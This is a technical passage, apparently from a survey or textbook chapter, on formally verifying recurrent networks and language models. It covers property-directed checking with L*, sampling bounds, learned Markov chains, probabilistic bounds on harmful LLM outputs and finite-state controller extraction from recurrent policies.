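Extract-then-check spends most of its effort on making the surrogate accurate everywhere, including in places that have no bearing on the rule. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, instead run the model checker on every hypothesis. Their algorithm, property-directed verification, works as follows:

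1. L\* queries the network until it has a hypothesis.
2. The model checker compares the hypothesis with the specification.
3. If it finds a counterexample, the network classifies that sequence. If the network accepts it, the algorithm reports a violation and stops. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and L\* uses it to correct the hypothesis and returns to step 1.
4. If the model checker finds nothing, the algorithm draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. L\* uses any such sequence to correct the hypothesis and returns to step 1. If there is none in the sample, the algorithm reports "satisfied".

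Spurious counterexamples are therefore useful, because each one is a disagreement between the hypothesis and the network that an equivalence query would otherwise have to find. Step 4 is easier than a full equivalence query because it ignores sequences that the hypothesis accepts and the network rejects. No such sequence can be a violation that checking the hypothesis missed.

On the screening network, the spurious rs leads L\* to the three-state hypothesis, which satisfies the rule, so the algorithm turns to sampling. Khmelnitsky and colleagues choose each symbol at random and end the sequence with a fixed probability at every step. With a stopping probability of 0.1, the sequences average nine symbols, and about 1.2 percent of them expose the memory failure, so the sampler needs about 80 draws on average. L\* then adds the missing state, the model checker returns roos, and running the network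 on roos confirms the violation. In this example the sampled sequence would already have violated the rule, but the published algorithm does not check it against the specification. Returning to L\* is still useful because it replaces a random and possibly long sequence with the shortest violation.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let *N* be the set of sequences that the network accepts, *H* the set that the hypothesis accepts, and *P* the set that the specification permits. The theorem has two parts:

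- A reported counterexample is a real violation.
- If the algorithm reports "satisfied", then with confidence at least 1 − γ, a random sequence violates the rule (lies in *N* but outside *P*) with probability below ε.

The first part holds because step 3 reports only sequences that the specification forbids and the network has just accepted. For the second part, the model checker has established that *H* lies inside *P*, so any sequence in *N* but outside *P* is also outside *H*. The sampling test has shown, with confidence 1 − γ, that sequences in *N* but outside *H* have a total probability below ε. The violations are a subset of these, so their total probability is also below ε.

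The theorem applies only if the algorithm stops, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues cannot guarantee for a network whose language is not regular. The bound is relative to all sampled sequences, not just the accepted ones. If ε is 0.0005 and the network accepts one sampled sequence in 3,000, every accepted sequence could break the rule and the theorem's conclusion would still be true. The sampled sequences may also not resemble those the network receives in use.

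### How many samples the guarantee needs

Khmelnitsky and colleagues give two formulas for the size of the sample. The first comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average:

*n* = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)

With ε = γ = 0.0005, the values in their main experiment, this comes to about 16.6 million sequences. The second formula, which goes back to Angluin, depends on the number *k* of earlier sampling tests in the same run:

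*m* = (ln(1/γ) + (*k* + 1) ln 2) / ε

For the first test this comes to about 16,600 sequences, a thousand times fewer.

The formulas differ so much because Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample needed to estimate an unknown error rate to within ε, whatever that rate is, while the second formula covers only samples with no errors. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the sample for Hoeffding's inequality must grow with 1/ε². For the second formula, if the true error rate is at least ε, the probability that *m* independent draws contain no errors is at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is below *e*^(−ε*m*). Setting the last bound equal to γ gives *m* = ln(1/γ)/ε, or about 15,200.

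The ln 2 terms account for repeated testing. The algorithm may run many sampling tests before one succeeds, and each is another chance for a bad hypothesis to pass by luck. The risk is limited to γ/2 in the first test, γ/4 in the second and so on, which keeps the total below γ. Each round needs about 1,400 more sequences than the last. The smaller formula is enough because the algorithm abandons a test at the first disagreement, so it returns "satisfied" only after a test with zero errors. The smaller formula is also enough for plain sampling without a surrogate, which stops at the first violation.

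### Experiments on random automata

To compare the methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols, and trained an LSTM network (a common type of RNN) on each. They derived 138 specifications from the same DFAs by turning some of the rejecting states into accepting ones. A perfectly trained network would satisfy all of these, so every violation is a genuine error of training. They gave each method ten minutes per specification:

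| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average counterexample length | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Extract-then-check did badly on every measure except counterexample length. Its final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method, and it needed about 130 times as many queries. Most of that work went into reproducing details of the network that were irrelevant to the specification.

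Random sampling and the property-directed method are closer in performance than their average times indicate. Sampling found more violations, 122 against 109, and its average time includes the runs in which it found nothing. If the averages cover all 138 runs, at most two of the 16 unsuccessful sampling runs can have completed the 16.6 million draws required by the Hoeffding formula, and the others must have hit the ten-minute limit. Excluding the runs that hit the limit, sampling took roughly 25 to 35 seconds per run. Much of the property-directed method's apparent speed advantage therefore comes from its smaller sample, which lets it stop earlier when it finds nothing.

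Stopping earlier means missing some violations. Since the average was 21 seconds, at most four runs can have timed out, so at least 25 of the 29 property-directed runs that found no violation must have ended with "satisfied". Sampling found violations in at least 13 of those 29 cases, so at least nine "satisfied" verdicts were, strictly speaking, wrong. These verdicts are consistent with the theorem, which allows violations with a probability below 0.0005, but they show that such violations are common in practice, at least for networks like these, which had to reach only 95 percent accuracy on their training data.

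The choice of sampler also affects the results. In a second experiment, with a five-minute limit, Khmelnitsky and colleagues changed only how step 4 finds its sequences. With uniformly random symbols, the method found 94 violations. With sequences generated from the current hypothesis, both accepted and rejected, it found 109 and took less than half as long. A third version searched for sequences on which the network's output was close to the threshold between accepting and rejecting, and found only 30. Khmelnitsky and colleagues attribute this to the scoring function that steered the search. Changing the sampler also changes what "satisfied" means, because ε is a probability under the distribution that produced the sample. The third version does not draw independent random sequences, so the theorem's proof does not cover it.

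The property-directed method has a clear advantage in the counterexamples it finds. They were a tenth as long as those from sampling, and they come with an automaton whose loops can be used to look for longer ones. In the counterexample abcee, for instance, abce formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated abce up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting sequence.

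They then automated the procedure. For each counterexample, a program follows its path through the product of hypothesis and specification, looks for loops at every state on the path, and creates 100 sequences per loop by repeating it 1 to 100 times. If the network wrongly accepts more than 20 of these sequences, the program reports a "faulty flow". It reported one for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. The threshold is lenient, since a loop can qualify even if the network correctly rejects most of its sequences. Even so, most of the errors belonged to larger patterns, which a developer can correct more easily than a single odd sequence.

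### Contact tracing and robustness

A second set of experiments used records of who met whom, and when, in schools, workplaces, households, a hospital and a conference. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise possible chains of infection, meaning sequences of people in which each meeting happens later than the one before. The specification left out the times and required only that each person in the chain had met the next.

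All three methods found a violation in every network, although the networks averaged 99 percent accuracy on test data. The property-directed method needed surrogates of only two states and took 0.41 seconds on average. Random sampling took 0.48 seconds, and extract-then-check took almost eleven minutes. Every property-directed counterexample was a chain of just two people, so the wrong connection was easy to identify. Of the seven counterexamples from random sampling, six had two to seven people and one had 71. When errors are this easy to find, a surrogate saves little time over random sampling. The two-person chains are also shorter than any used in training, which had between 5 and 15 people, so errors on them matter less if the network will never have to classify such short chains.

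The same algorithm can test robustness, meaning whether small changes to a sequence leave the network's classification unchanged. The sequences within a given number of substitutions of an accepted sequence form a finite set, which a DFA can recognise. Checking that the network accepts every sequence in this set becomes an ordinary check once the network's accept and reject outputs are swapped. The set can be very large. For example, a sequence of 500 a's and b's has about 255 billion variants with exactly five substitutions.

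On two simple languages, with ε = γ = 0.01, property-directed verification took 15.7 seconds on average and plain sampling took 24.0. On models of a communication protocol and an online shop, property-directed verification mostly took between 10 and 20 seconds, while sampling time grew in proportion to sequence length. Every method certified every network as robust, so the experiment compares how long the methods take to reach a "satisfied" verdict but doesn't show how well they find failures of robustness.

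### Learning the violations directly

Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use L\* to learn the set of violations, the sequences that the network accepts and the rule forbids, instead of a surrogate of the whole network. To answer a membership query, a program runs the network on the sequence, checks it against the rule, and returns yes only if the sequence is a violation. The method does not need a separate model checker.

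If the learned automaton accepts nothing, violations have a probability of at most ε with confidence 1 − γ, as in property-directed verification. If it accepts any sequence, the network certainly violates the rule, because L\* makes a state accepting only if the observation table contains a yes for some concrete sequence, and that sequence is a real violation. The automaton is still an approximation, so other sequences it accepts may not violate the rule.

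To make sure that learning ends, Mayr and colleagues limit the number of states. If learning stops early and the automaton disagrees with *k* of the *m* sequences in a sample, the bound on the error rises from ε to

(ε*m* + ln C(*m*, *k*)) / (*m* − *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. With ε = 0.01 and a sample of 600, five disagreements raise the bound from 1 percent to 5.6 percent.

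The rule need not be a DFA, because the method only needs a yes-or-no answer from it for a given sequence. Mayr and colleagues checked a network trained on balanced parentheses against the grammar, which no DFA can express, and found no violation. The rule can also be another network. They trained one network on a Tomita language and a second on part of that language. Both passed a check that they accepted only sequences from the language. But when the researchers checked for disagreement between the two networks, the method returned a non-empty automaton, and inspection showed that the second network rejected the empty sequence.

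Until this method finds its first violation, every entry in the table is "no" and the hypothesis is empty. The equivalence test is then just random sampling, with the smaller of the two sample sizes. The learning contributes nothing to a "satisfied" verdict and doesn't help locate the first violation. In property-directed verification, the model checker can guide that search by deriving candidates from the structure of the hypothesis.

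Five runs on the same network, all at the loosest setting, show the consequence. The network was trained on two kinds of brackets and had 99.6 percent accuracy, so it did make mistakes. One run found a violation after 90 seconds. The reported running times imply that the other four ended within a few hundredths of a second without finding one.

Learning becomes useful once the first violation turns up, because the automaton describes the error. Mayr and colleagues added forbidden sequences to the training data of a network that modelled an online shop, to see whether the method would find them. The network had learned to let customers buy with an empty shopping cart, and the automaton showed that this happened whenever a customer had opened a session and viewed the product list. Building the description took between 100 and 430 seconds on average, though the first violation usually turned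 up much sooner. Extracting the whole network took only 8 to 36 seconds.

Another network was trained to spot anomalies in the logs of a distributed file system. Thirteen types of message never occurred in the normal logs used for training, so the network should flag any log that contains one of them. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, it did not classify any anomalous log as normal. But by searching over possible sequences, the method found logs with these messages that the network classified as normal, the first within six seconds on average.

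The last case study concerned a network that recognises the TATA box, a short control region in human DNA. Every attempt to extract a DFA from the network ran out of time, while the direct method finished and reported "satisfied". At the strictest setting, it drew about 106,000 random sequences in 14 minutes. Mayr and colleagues present this as a case where their approach works and extraction fails. However, the result shows only that a random sample contained no violations. They do not report how many of the sampled sequences the network accepted, and the method would also have reported "satisfied" for a network that accepted none of them.

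*A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) describes a related method that learns a temporal logic formula instead of an automaton. The user writes one formula to specify a set of sequences, and the method learns a second formula that describes which of those sequences the network accepts. If the user enters the negation of a rule, the second formula describes the violations that the network accepts. A short formula may be easier to read than a DFA with hundreds of states, but the method's guarantee assumes that some formula in the logic can describe the network's behaviour.

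### Analysing the network itself

Other methods work directly on the network's own equations, so they need no surrogate, but they do need the network's weights, which the query-based methods never use. One of them fixes a maximum length and copies the update function once for every step, which turns the recurrent network into an ordinary feed-forward one. A constraint solver can then look for an input that violates the specification. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe a method of this kind, published by Akintunde and colleagues in 2019, as complete and fully automatic, but limited to properties of a bounded number of steps. For the screening network unrolled to 20 steps, it could prove, without relying on a sampling distribution, that no sequence of up to 20 symbols breaks the rule. The proof would not cover longer sequences.

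Reachability analysis computes which hidden vectors the network can reach after each step. Exact sets soon become too complicated, so most tools enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. If the enlarged set contains no violation, the rule holds up to that step. If it does contain one, the network may never actually reach it, just as a counterexample from a surrogate may be spurious. The enlargement also tends to accumulate from step to step.

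An invariant avoids the limit on sequence length. For the confidential-file rule, an analyst would look for three sets of hidden vectors, one for each of the specification's states: "clear", "pending" and "violated". The starting vector must lie in the "clear" set, the network's update on every symbol must carry each set into the set for the specification's next state, and the network must block every vector in the "violated" set. If such sets exist, the rule holds for sequences of any length, by induction on the number of symbols. The sets correspond to the abstract states of a surrogate, except that the analyst has proved the transitions correct rather than only observed them. Such sets are hard to find. Khmelnitsky and colleagues cite work from 2020 that infers invariants automatically and so avoids a larger unrolled network, but even this method verifies a property only within a fixed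 time interval.

No method can check every recurrent network against a specification. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) include the result that the emptiness problem for these networks is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every network whether it accepts any sequence. Checking a rule is at least as hard, because a rule that forbids everything holds exactly when the network accepts nothing. The result depends on exact arithmetic. A network in a real computer stores its vector in finitely many bits and so has finitely many states, but a vector of 100 32-bit numbers allows 2³²⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

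Size is the main obstacle in practice. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects both reachability analysis and extracted automata for networks that control agents. It argues that reachable sets become intractable as the sequence grows longer, even when one computes only an enclosure of them, and that the number of cells needed to divide the hidden space grows exponentially with the number of entries in the hidden vector. The second objection applies to grids and similar divisions, but not to L\*, which never uses the hidden vector.

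## Probabilistic model checking of Markov chains built from neural models

The checks described so far test whether a network allows any forbidden sequence. They are of little use for a model that picks its next output at random. At every step, a language model gives each token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary a positive probability, so in principle it can produce any text, including every harmful one. It is more useful to calculate how likely the model is to produce harmful text, and a Markov chain makes this possible because each of its transitions has a probability.

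### Computing the probability of failure

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced PCTL in 1994 as a language for such questions. Its formulas bound the probability of a temporal property. For example, P≤0.01 [F unsafe] is true if the probability that the chain eventually (F) reaches an unsafe state is at most 1 percent. Other operators express "always" (G) and "until" (U). Model checkers also accept P=? [F unsafe] and return the probability itself.

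For a rule that depends on history, such as the one about confidential files, the analyst first forms the product of the chain and the specification. The unsafe states are then the pairs whose specification state is "violated".

Let *x*(*s*) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is unsafe and 0 if no path leads from *s* to an unsafe state. For every other state,

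*x*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *t*) *x*(*t*)

where the sum runs over all states *t*, and *P*(*s*, *t*) is the probability of moving from *s* to *t*. There are as many linear equations as unknowns, and they have exactly one solution.

Take a process that at each step continues with probability 0.99, ends safely with probability 0.009 and fails with probability 0.001. It has one unknown, the probability *x* that a running process eventually fails:

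*x* = 0.99*x* + 0.009 × 0 + 0.001 × 1

This gives *x* = 0.001/0.01 = 0.10. A run lasts 100 steps on average, so a failure rate of one in a thousand per step becomes one in ten per run. The probability depends heavily on the time limit in the query. Within the first ten steps, the same process fails with a probability of about 1 percent.

Small errors grow in the same way. If an analyst estimates the probability of failure per step at 0.002 and that of continuing at 0.989, the equation gives 0.002/0.011, or about 0.18. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in each of two transition probabilities has raised the answer by about eight percentage points.

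### Estimating a chain from recorded runs

Analysts usually obtain the transition probabilities by dividing the number of times the system moved from state *i* to state *j* by the number of times it left *i*. ProbGuard, a runtime monitor for agents, learns its chain from recorded runs, and other monitors count moves between clusters of hidden vectors.

Counting can give badly wrong estimates when failures are rare. One run in ten of the process above fails, so there is a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰) that 30 recorded runs include no failures. In that case, the estimated probability of failure per step is exactly zero, and the model checker reports zero risk.

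Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, worked out how many observations are needed to learn a reliable chain. The easiest case is a single property, that a run fails before it returns to its starting state. They prove that the chain obtained by counting gives this property a probability exactly equal to the share of recorded runs that failed. In the three-outcome process, this holds because the number of steps cancels. If *f* of *n* runs fail over *N* steps in total, the estimates per step are *f*/*N* for failure and (*n* − *f*)/*N* for a safe end, so the equation gives (*f*/*N*)/(*n*/*N*) = *f*/*n*.

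For this one property, then, the chain is no better and no worse than a simple count of failed runs. If *p* is the observed share of failures, the estimate lies within ε of the truth with confidence 1 − δ once the number of runs reaches

*n* = (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) [1/4 − (|1/2 − *p*| − 2ε/3)²]

Estimating a failure probability of 0.10 to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 7,000 runs. The Hoeffding formula from the previous section, which does not depend on *p*, gives about 18,400.

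The chain matches the count by arithmetic alone, so the match holds even if the system is not a Markov chain. An analyst who merges two intermediate states that behave differently still gets the right total from the start state. Other values computed from the chain, such as the risk from an intermediate state, are not guaranteed to be correct.

A guarantee that covers many properties at once is harder to get. Bazille and colleagues prove that no learning method can provide one for all of linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe single runs. But they provide one for computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas state what can or must happen from a given state. This guarantee covers, for example, the probability of reaching any chosen set of states. It requires the analyst to know in advance which transitions are possible, and the runs to visit every state often enough.

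This guarantee does not cover PCTL formulas with a threshold. The statement "the probability of failure is at most 0.10" is true of the three-outcome process, but any overestimate of that probability makes it false. It is safer to compute the probability and then compare it with the threshold, allowing a margin for error.

How many visits are enough depends on the chain's *conditioning*. Consider all the states from which the chain can still reach a given target. From each of them, there is some probability that the chain leaves this group within ℓ steps, either by reaching the target or by losing any chance of reaching it. The conditioning is the smallest of these probabilities, where ℓ is the lowest number of steps that makes all of them positive. If the errors in each state's transition probabilities add up to at most η, the error in the probability of reaching the target is below

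ℓη / conditioning

In the example, the group contains only the running state, which the process leaves with probability 0.01 at each step. The conditioning is therefore 0.01, with ℓ = 1. The mistaken estimate changed two probabilities by 0.001 each, so η is 0.002. The resulting bound is 0.2, and the actual error is 0.08.

Slowly changing chains need a lot of data because the required number of visits grows with the square of ℓ/conditioning. At the settings Bazille and colleagues used in their main experiments, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their theorem requires about 630,000 recorded steps of the three-outcome process, whereas the failure property alone requires 103 runs, or about 10,000 steps. If the process took ten times as long to end, the theorem's requirement would rise about ninetyfold. The theorem's requirements may still be too low, because its proof bounds the largest error among a state's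 transitions, but the theorem uses the sum of those errors. An analyst who relies on the guarantee should therefore require a smaller error per transition.

Their test systems were mostly less demanding than this example. On four of the five, the guarantee for all of CTL took 4.3 to 7 times as many observations as the guarantee for one property. The exception was a 64-state model of nine components that break down and return to service. The nine are almost never all down at once, but a guarantee for every property must also cover what happens after they are.

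Slow chains are a problem for other methods too. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, studied chains that run forever and are observed as one long sequence. For any learning method, the number of observations needed depends on how quickly the chain forgets its starting point and how rare its rarest state is.

Laplace smoothing removes the zeros that counting produces. It adds a constant *c* to the count of every transition that the analyst considers possible. If the system left state *i* *n*ᵢ times, *n*ᵢⱼ of them for state *j*, and *i* has *k*ᵢ possible successors, the estimate becomes

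(*n*ᵢⱼ + *c*) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ*c*)

Suppose again that 30 runs contain no failure. With *c* = 1, the smoothed chain has one failure for every 31 safe ends, so the probability of failure is 1/32, or about 3 percent. With *c* = 0.1, it is 0.3 percent. Failure is now possible in the chain, but its probability comes from the analyst's constant and not from the data. Bazille and colleagues choose the constant so that smoothing adds at most a tenth of the permitted statistical error. A transition that nobody thought possible still has zero probability after smoothing.

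The CTL guarantee also assumes that the system is a Markov chain with known states. A surrogate breaks this assumption if it merges situations that lead to different future behavior, and recording more runs does not fix this.

### Building a chain from next-token probabilities

There is no need to estimate transition probabilities when the model computes them, as a language model does for the next token. If each state is the whole text so far, these probabilities define an exact Markov chain. The chain's size makes it hard to check, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²² possible five-token continuations.

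Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, therefore check a truncated chain. Their tool, LLMChecker, needs a prompt, a number of tokens *L*, and a function that gives any text a whole-number score, for instance for how far it leans towards male or female terms. It builds the chain as follows:

1. Run the model on the text so far and sort the possible next tokens by probability.
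2. Keep the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to at least α, but never keep more than *k*.
3. For each of these tokens, add a state for the extended text and its score, and a transition with the model's own probability.
4. Send the remaining probability to a terminal state that stands for everything discarded.
5. Repeat this for every new text until *L* tokens have been added.

The model checker Storm then evaluates the PCTL query. The chain is a tree because texts only grow, so the solution of the equations is the total probability of the paths that reach a text with the property.

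The truncation works best for models that concentrate their probability on a few tokens. On 153 sample prompts, the Gemma models' three most likely tokens had an average combined probability of more than 90 percent. Llama 2 spread its probability more widely.

Gross and colleagues tested six models that are small by current standards: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and 7B, Mistral 7B, Genstruct 7B and BERT. The properties they checked concerned gender, sentiment, readability and similarity to a copyrighted text. The table shows a selection of their results. Its last column gives α^*L*, a lower bound on the probability that the chain keeps if the limit *k* never cuts a list short.

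| Opening text | Property | Model | α, *k*, *L* | Result | Least share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player won because | leans male at some point | Mistral 7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 0.0365 | 0.33 |
| The player won because | leans female at some point | Mistral 7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 0.0030 | 0.33 |
| Lolita, light of my life, | close to the original after five tokens | Gemma 2B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
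| Lolita, light of my life, | close to the original after five tokens | Gemma 7B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| The exam was | positive at some point | Llama 2 7B | 0.9, 5, 4 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| The exam was | negative at some point | Llama 2 7B | 0.9, 5, 4 | 0.003 | 0.66 |
| Our story | readable throughout | Gemma 2B | 0.6, 3, 10 | 0.0158 | 0.006 |

Each chain for Mistral had more than 250,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The written conclusions do not always match the numbers. For example, Gross and colleagues describe Llama 2's texts about the exam as mostly negative, although the positive result is about three times the negative one.

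The results for "at some point" are lower bounds for the full model, because the tool uses the model's probabilities without rescaling them and discarded texts can only add to the total. In the first two rows, the chain may have left out two thirds of the probability, or more if the limit *k* took effect. The true value could be as high as about 0.7 in either row, so the figures do not prove that Mistral leans male. Similarly, a result of zero proves only that no text in the chain has the property. For "throughout", even the direction of the error depends on the score the tool gives the discarded state.

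One comparison suggests that the limit *k* itself has little effect on the result. For Gemma 2B and two tokens, a chain with α = 0.9 and practically no limit had 9,637 states and gave a probability of 0.005, while a limit of nine tokens reduced the chain to 499 states and gave 0.004. But even the larger chain may have left out 19 percent of the probability. Each result also applies to only one prompt. Replacing "player" with synonyms such as "athlete" or "contestant" considerably changed the probability of a male-leaning text.

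Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used the same truncation to measure how much probability a model assigns to harmful continuations when its most likely answer is a refusal. Four models gave no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most probable token. In the truncated trees, however, the probability of a harmful continuation was 0.211 for a Mistral model and at most 0.004 for the other three.

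They treat the discarded probability as an "unknown" state and say that at least α^*L* of the total probability is kept if the limit *k* never takes effect. With α = 0.99 and *L* = 8, this would be 92 percent. But they kept at most two tokens per step, so the guarantee applies only where two tokens always reach 99 percent.

To test the measure, they compared it with the share of harmful answers among 100 sampled responses to each prompt, using 540 prompts per model. The rank correlations were between 0.53 and 0.73, so the truncated probability is useful for finding risky prompts, even where it estimates the risk poorly.

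### Bounds without a surrogate

An analyst can estimate the probability of a harmful response without a Markov chain by sampling complete responses, counting the harmful ones and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. For the 30 runs without a failure, the 95 percent interval is 0 to 11.6 percent, which is far more informative than an estimate of zero. The weakness of this method is that the lower bound stays at zero until the sample contains a harmful response.

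Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, raise the lower bound on the probability of harm by searching for harmful responses. Their method explores part of the tree of possible texts. It repeatedly extends the most promising text by one token and uses an oracle (a word list, a classifier or a human) to check whether each new text is harmful. If one is, the method adds its probability to a running total and stops extending that text. The total is a lower bound because exploring more branches can only increase it.

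The search ranks texts partly by the model's internal activations. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, average the activations in each group, and take the difference as a "harmful direction". A text ranks highly if its activations point in that direction and the model is likely to produce it. If the direction is poor, the search finds fewer harmful texts, and the resulting bound is lower but still valid.

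This argument holds only if the oracle can evaluate unfinished texts and a harmful text remains harmful whatever follows. The bound applies to one prompt and to responses up to a fixed length, which was 128 tokens in the experiments.

The published pseudocode takes probabilities from a distribution limited to the *K* most likely tokens. If the program rescales these to add up to one, as is usual in this kind of sampling, the bound applies to the model used with that limit, not to its full distribution. The second phase of the search also doesn't remove a harmful text from the candidates after counting it, so an implementation must add that step to avoid counting the same probability twice.

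With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response to any of four test prompts. One prompt asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and the oracle was a list of three chemicals. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using its unmodified probabilities and *K* = 10, the method gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was 0 to 0.052. For Microsoft's Phi-4 on a similar prompt, the lower bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper end of the interval was 0.264.

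These lower bounds confirm that a harmful response is possible, but they leave a gap of five orders of magnitude for the first model and thirteen for the second. The harmful responses the search finds may be more useful in practice, because developers can train the model to avoid them.

The method needs no surrogate, because each state represents a single situation and all the probabilities come from the model itself. LLMChecker's chain is similar, since each of its non-terminal states is an individual text. The model checker adds a wider choice of temporal properties.

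A claim of safety needs an upper bound on harm, which the tree can also provide. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's probability among responses that satisfy a requirement, responses that violate it, and unresolved text. The first part is a lower bound on the probability of compliance, and the sum of the first and third is an upper bound. Discarded tokens count as unresolved, so the bounds remain valid under truncation, though the interval between them can widen. The method always extends the most probable unresolved text, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer runs of the model to resolve every text above a chosen probability.

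The experiments covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and used 300 prompts per task, a mix of ordinary benchmark requests and adversarial instructions. Verification took about two minutes per prompt. For responses of up to 32 tokens, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic answer were 0.03 and 0.32 for Gemma 3 12B, and 0.68 and 0.91 for Qwen3 4B. These intervals are narrow enough to distinguish the two models. On insecure code, however, 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts, depending on the model, remained undecided when checking whether the probability of a compliant response was at least 90 percent.

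Wadhwa and colleagues report that on toxicity their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did. That verifier adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it has seen, which covers the distribution very slowly. An ordinary confidence interval would do much better. The budget of 2,500 model runs allows about 78 full responses, and if only a fifth of these were non-toxic, a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval would have an upper limit of roughly 0.3, far below 0.9. The tree's advantage is that its bounds are certain, while a confidence interval has a small chance of being wrong.

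They also implemented the method of Nazeri and colleagues. With the same budget, it proved fewer prompts risky, and it could not prove any safe because it gives only a lower bound on harm. Response length remains the main limit for all these trees, because the number of texts to explore grows quickly with every token and more of the probability stays unresolved. For long responses, and for agents that take many steps, the practical options are sampling or a smaller chain that merges many situations into each abstract state.

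## Checking recurrent control policies together with their environment

A control policy is a network that receives an observation at each step, such as a camera image or a robot's distance to the nearest wall, and chooses the next action. Whether an action is safe depends on the environment. Moving left, for example, is harmless in an open room but causes a collision if an obstacle is there. An analyst therefore can't verify that a policy avoids collisions by checking the policy alone. The check needs a Markov chain that also includes the environment's response to every action.

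### One chain from a controller and an environment

The usual model of the environment is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It has finitely many states and actions, and it gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. The policy receives only an observation of the state, and many states can produce the same observation. The policy therefore needs memory, which is why engineers use recurrent networks for such tasks.

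The surrogate for the policy is a *finite-state controller*, which has a finite set of memory nodes. In node *n*, with observation *z*, it chooses action *a* with probability α(*a* | *n*, *z*) and then moves to node δ(*n*, *z*, *a*). When the controller runs in the POMDP, the two together form a Markov chain whose states are pairs of an environment state *s* and a memory node *n*. The probability of moving from (*s*, *n*) to (*s*′, *n*′) is

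Σ α(*a* | *n*, *O*(*s*)) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

Here *O*(*s*) is the observation in state *s*, *T* gives the environment's probabilities, and the sum runs over the actions that lead the controller from *n* to *n*′. A model checker can then solve the reachability equations from the previous section.

In a small example from *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021), an agent starts in one of three equally likely states, all of which produce the observation "blue", and must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-memory-node controller that always goes up reaches the target with probability 1/3, while a two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

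Checking a given controller takes time polynomial in the size of the chain, but finding a suitable one is undecidable in general. Carr and colleagues therefore train a network to produce a policy, extract a controller from the network, and check that controller with the model checker.

### Quantising the network's memory

Their extraction method comes from Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. Koul and colleagues first run the trained policy and record its hidden vectors. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to encode these vectors with units that can only take the values −1, 0 and 1, so *B* units give 3^*B* possible codes. They insert the autoencoder into the policy's memory loop, so that the hidden vector passes through the code at every step, and a second autoencoder does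 the same for the observations. If performance drops, they train the modified network to reproduce the original's action probabilities. Finally, they run it again, record which code follows which, and merge states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

Clustering leaves the network as it was, whereas this method changes it into one whose memory really is finite. Koul and colleagues applied the method to six Atari games, with four combinations of code sizes for each:

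| Game | Original score | Score after quantising | States recorded | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

Koul and colleagues traced the losses in the last two games to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player must press a button to continue after clearing the first board. The quantised network never pressed it, so the game timed out. Such an error hardly affects average agreement with the original network, but safety rules often concern rare situations.

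### What the extracted states mean

Koul and colleagues concluded from the merged machine for Pong that the policy reacts to the current image and doesn't use its memory. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, looked at the machines before merging and reached a different conclusion. One of their machines for Pong had 383 states, and the next state never depended on the observation, so the policy was a fixed sequence of moves. After merging, the same machine had three states, and the observation mattered in all three.

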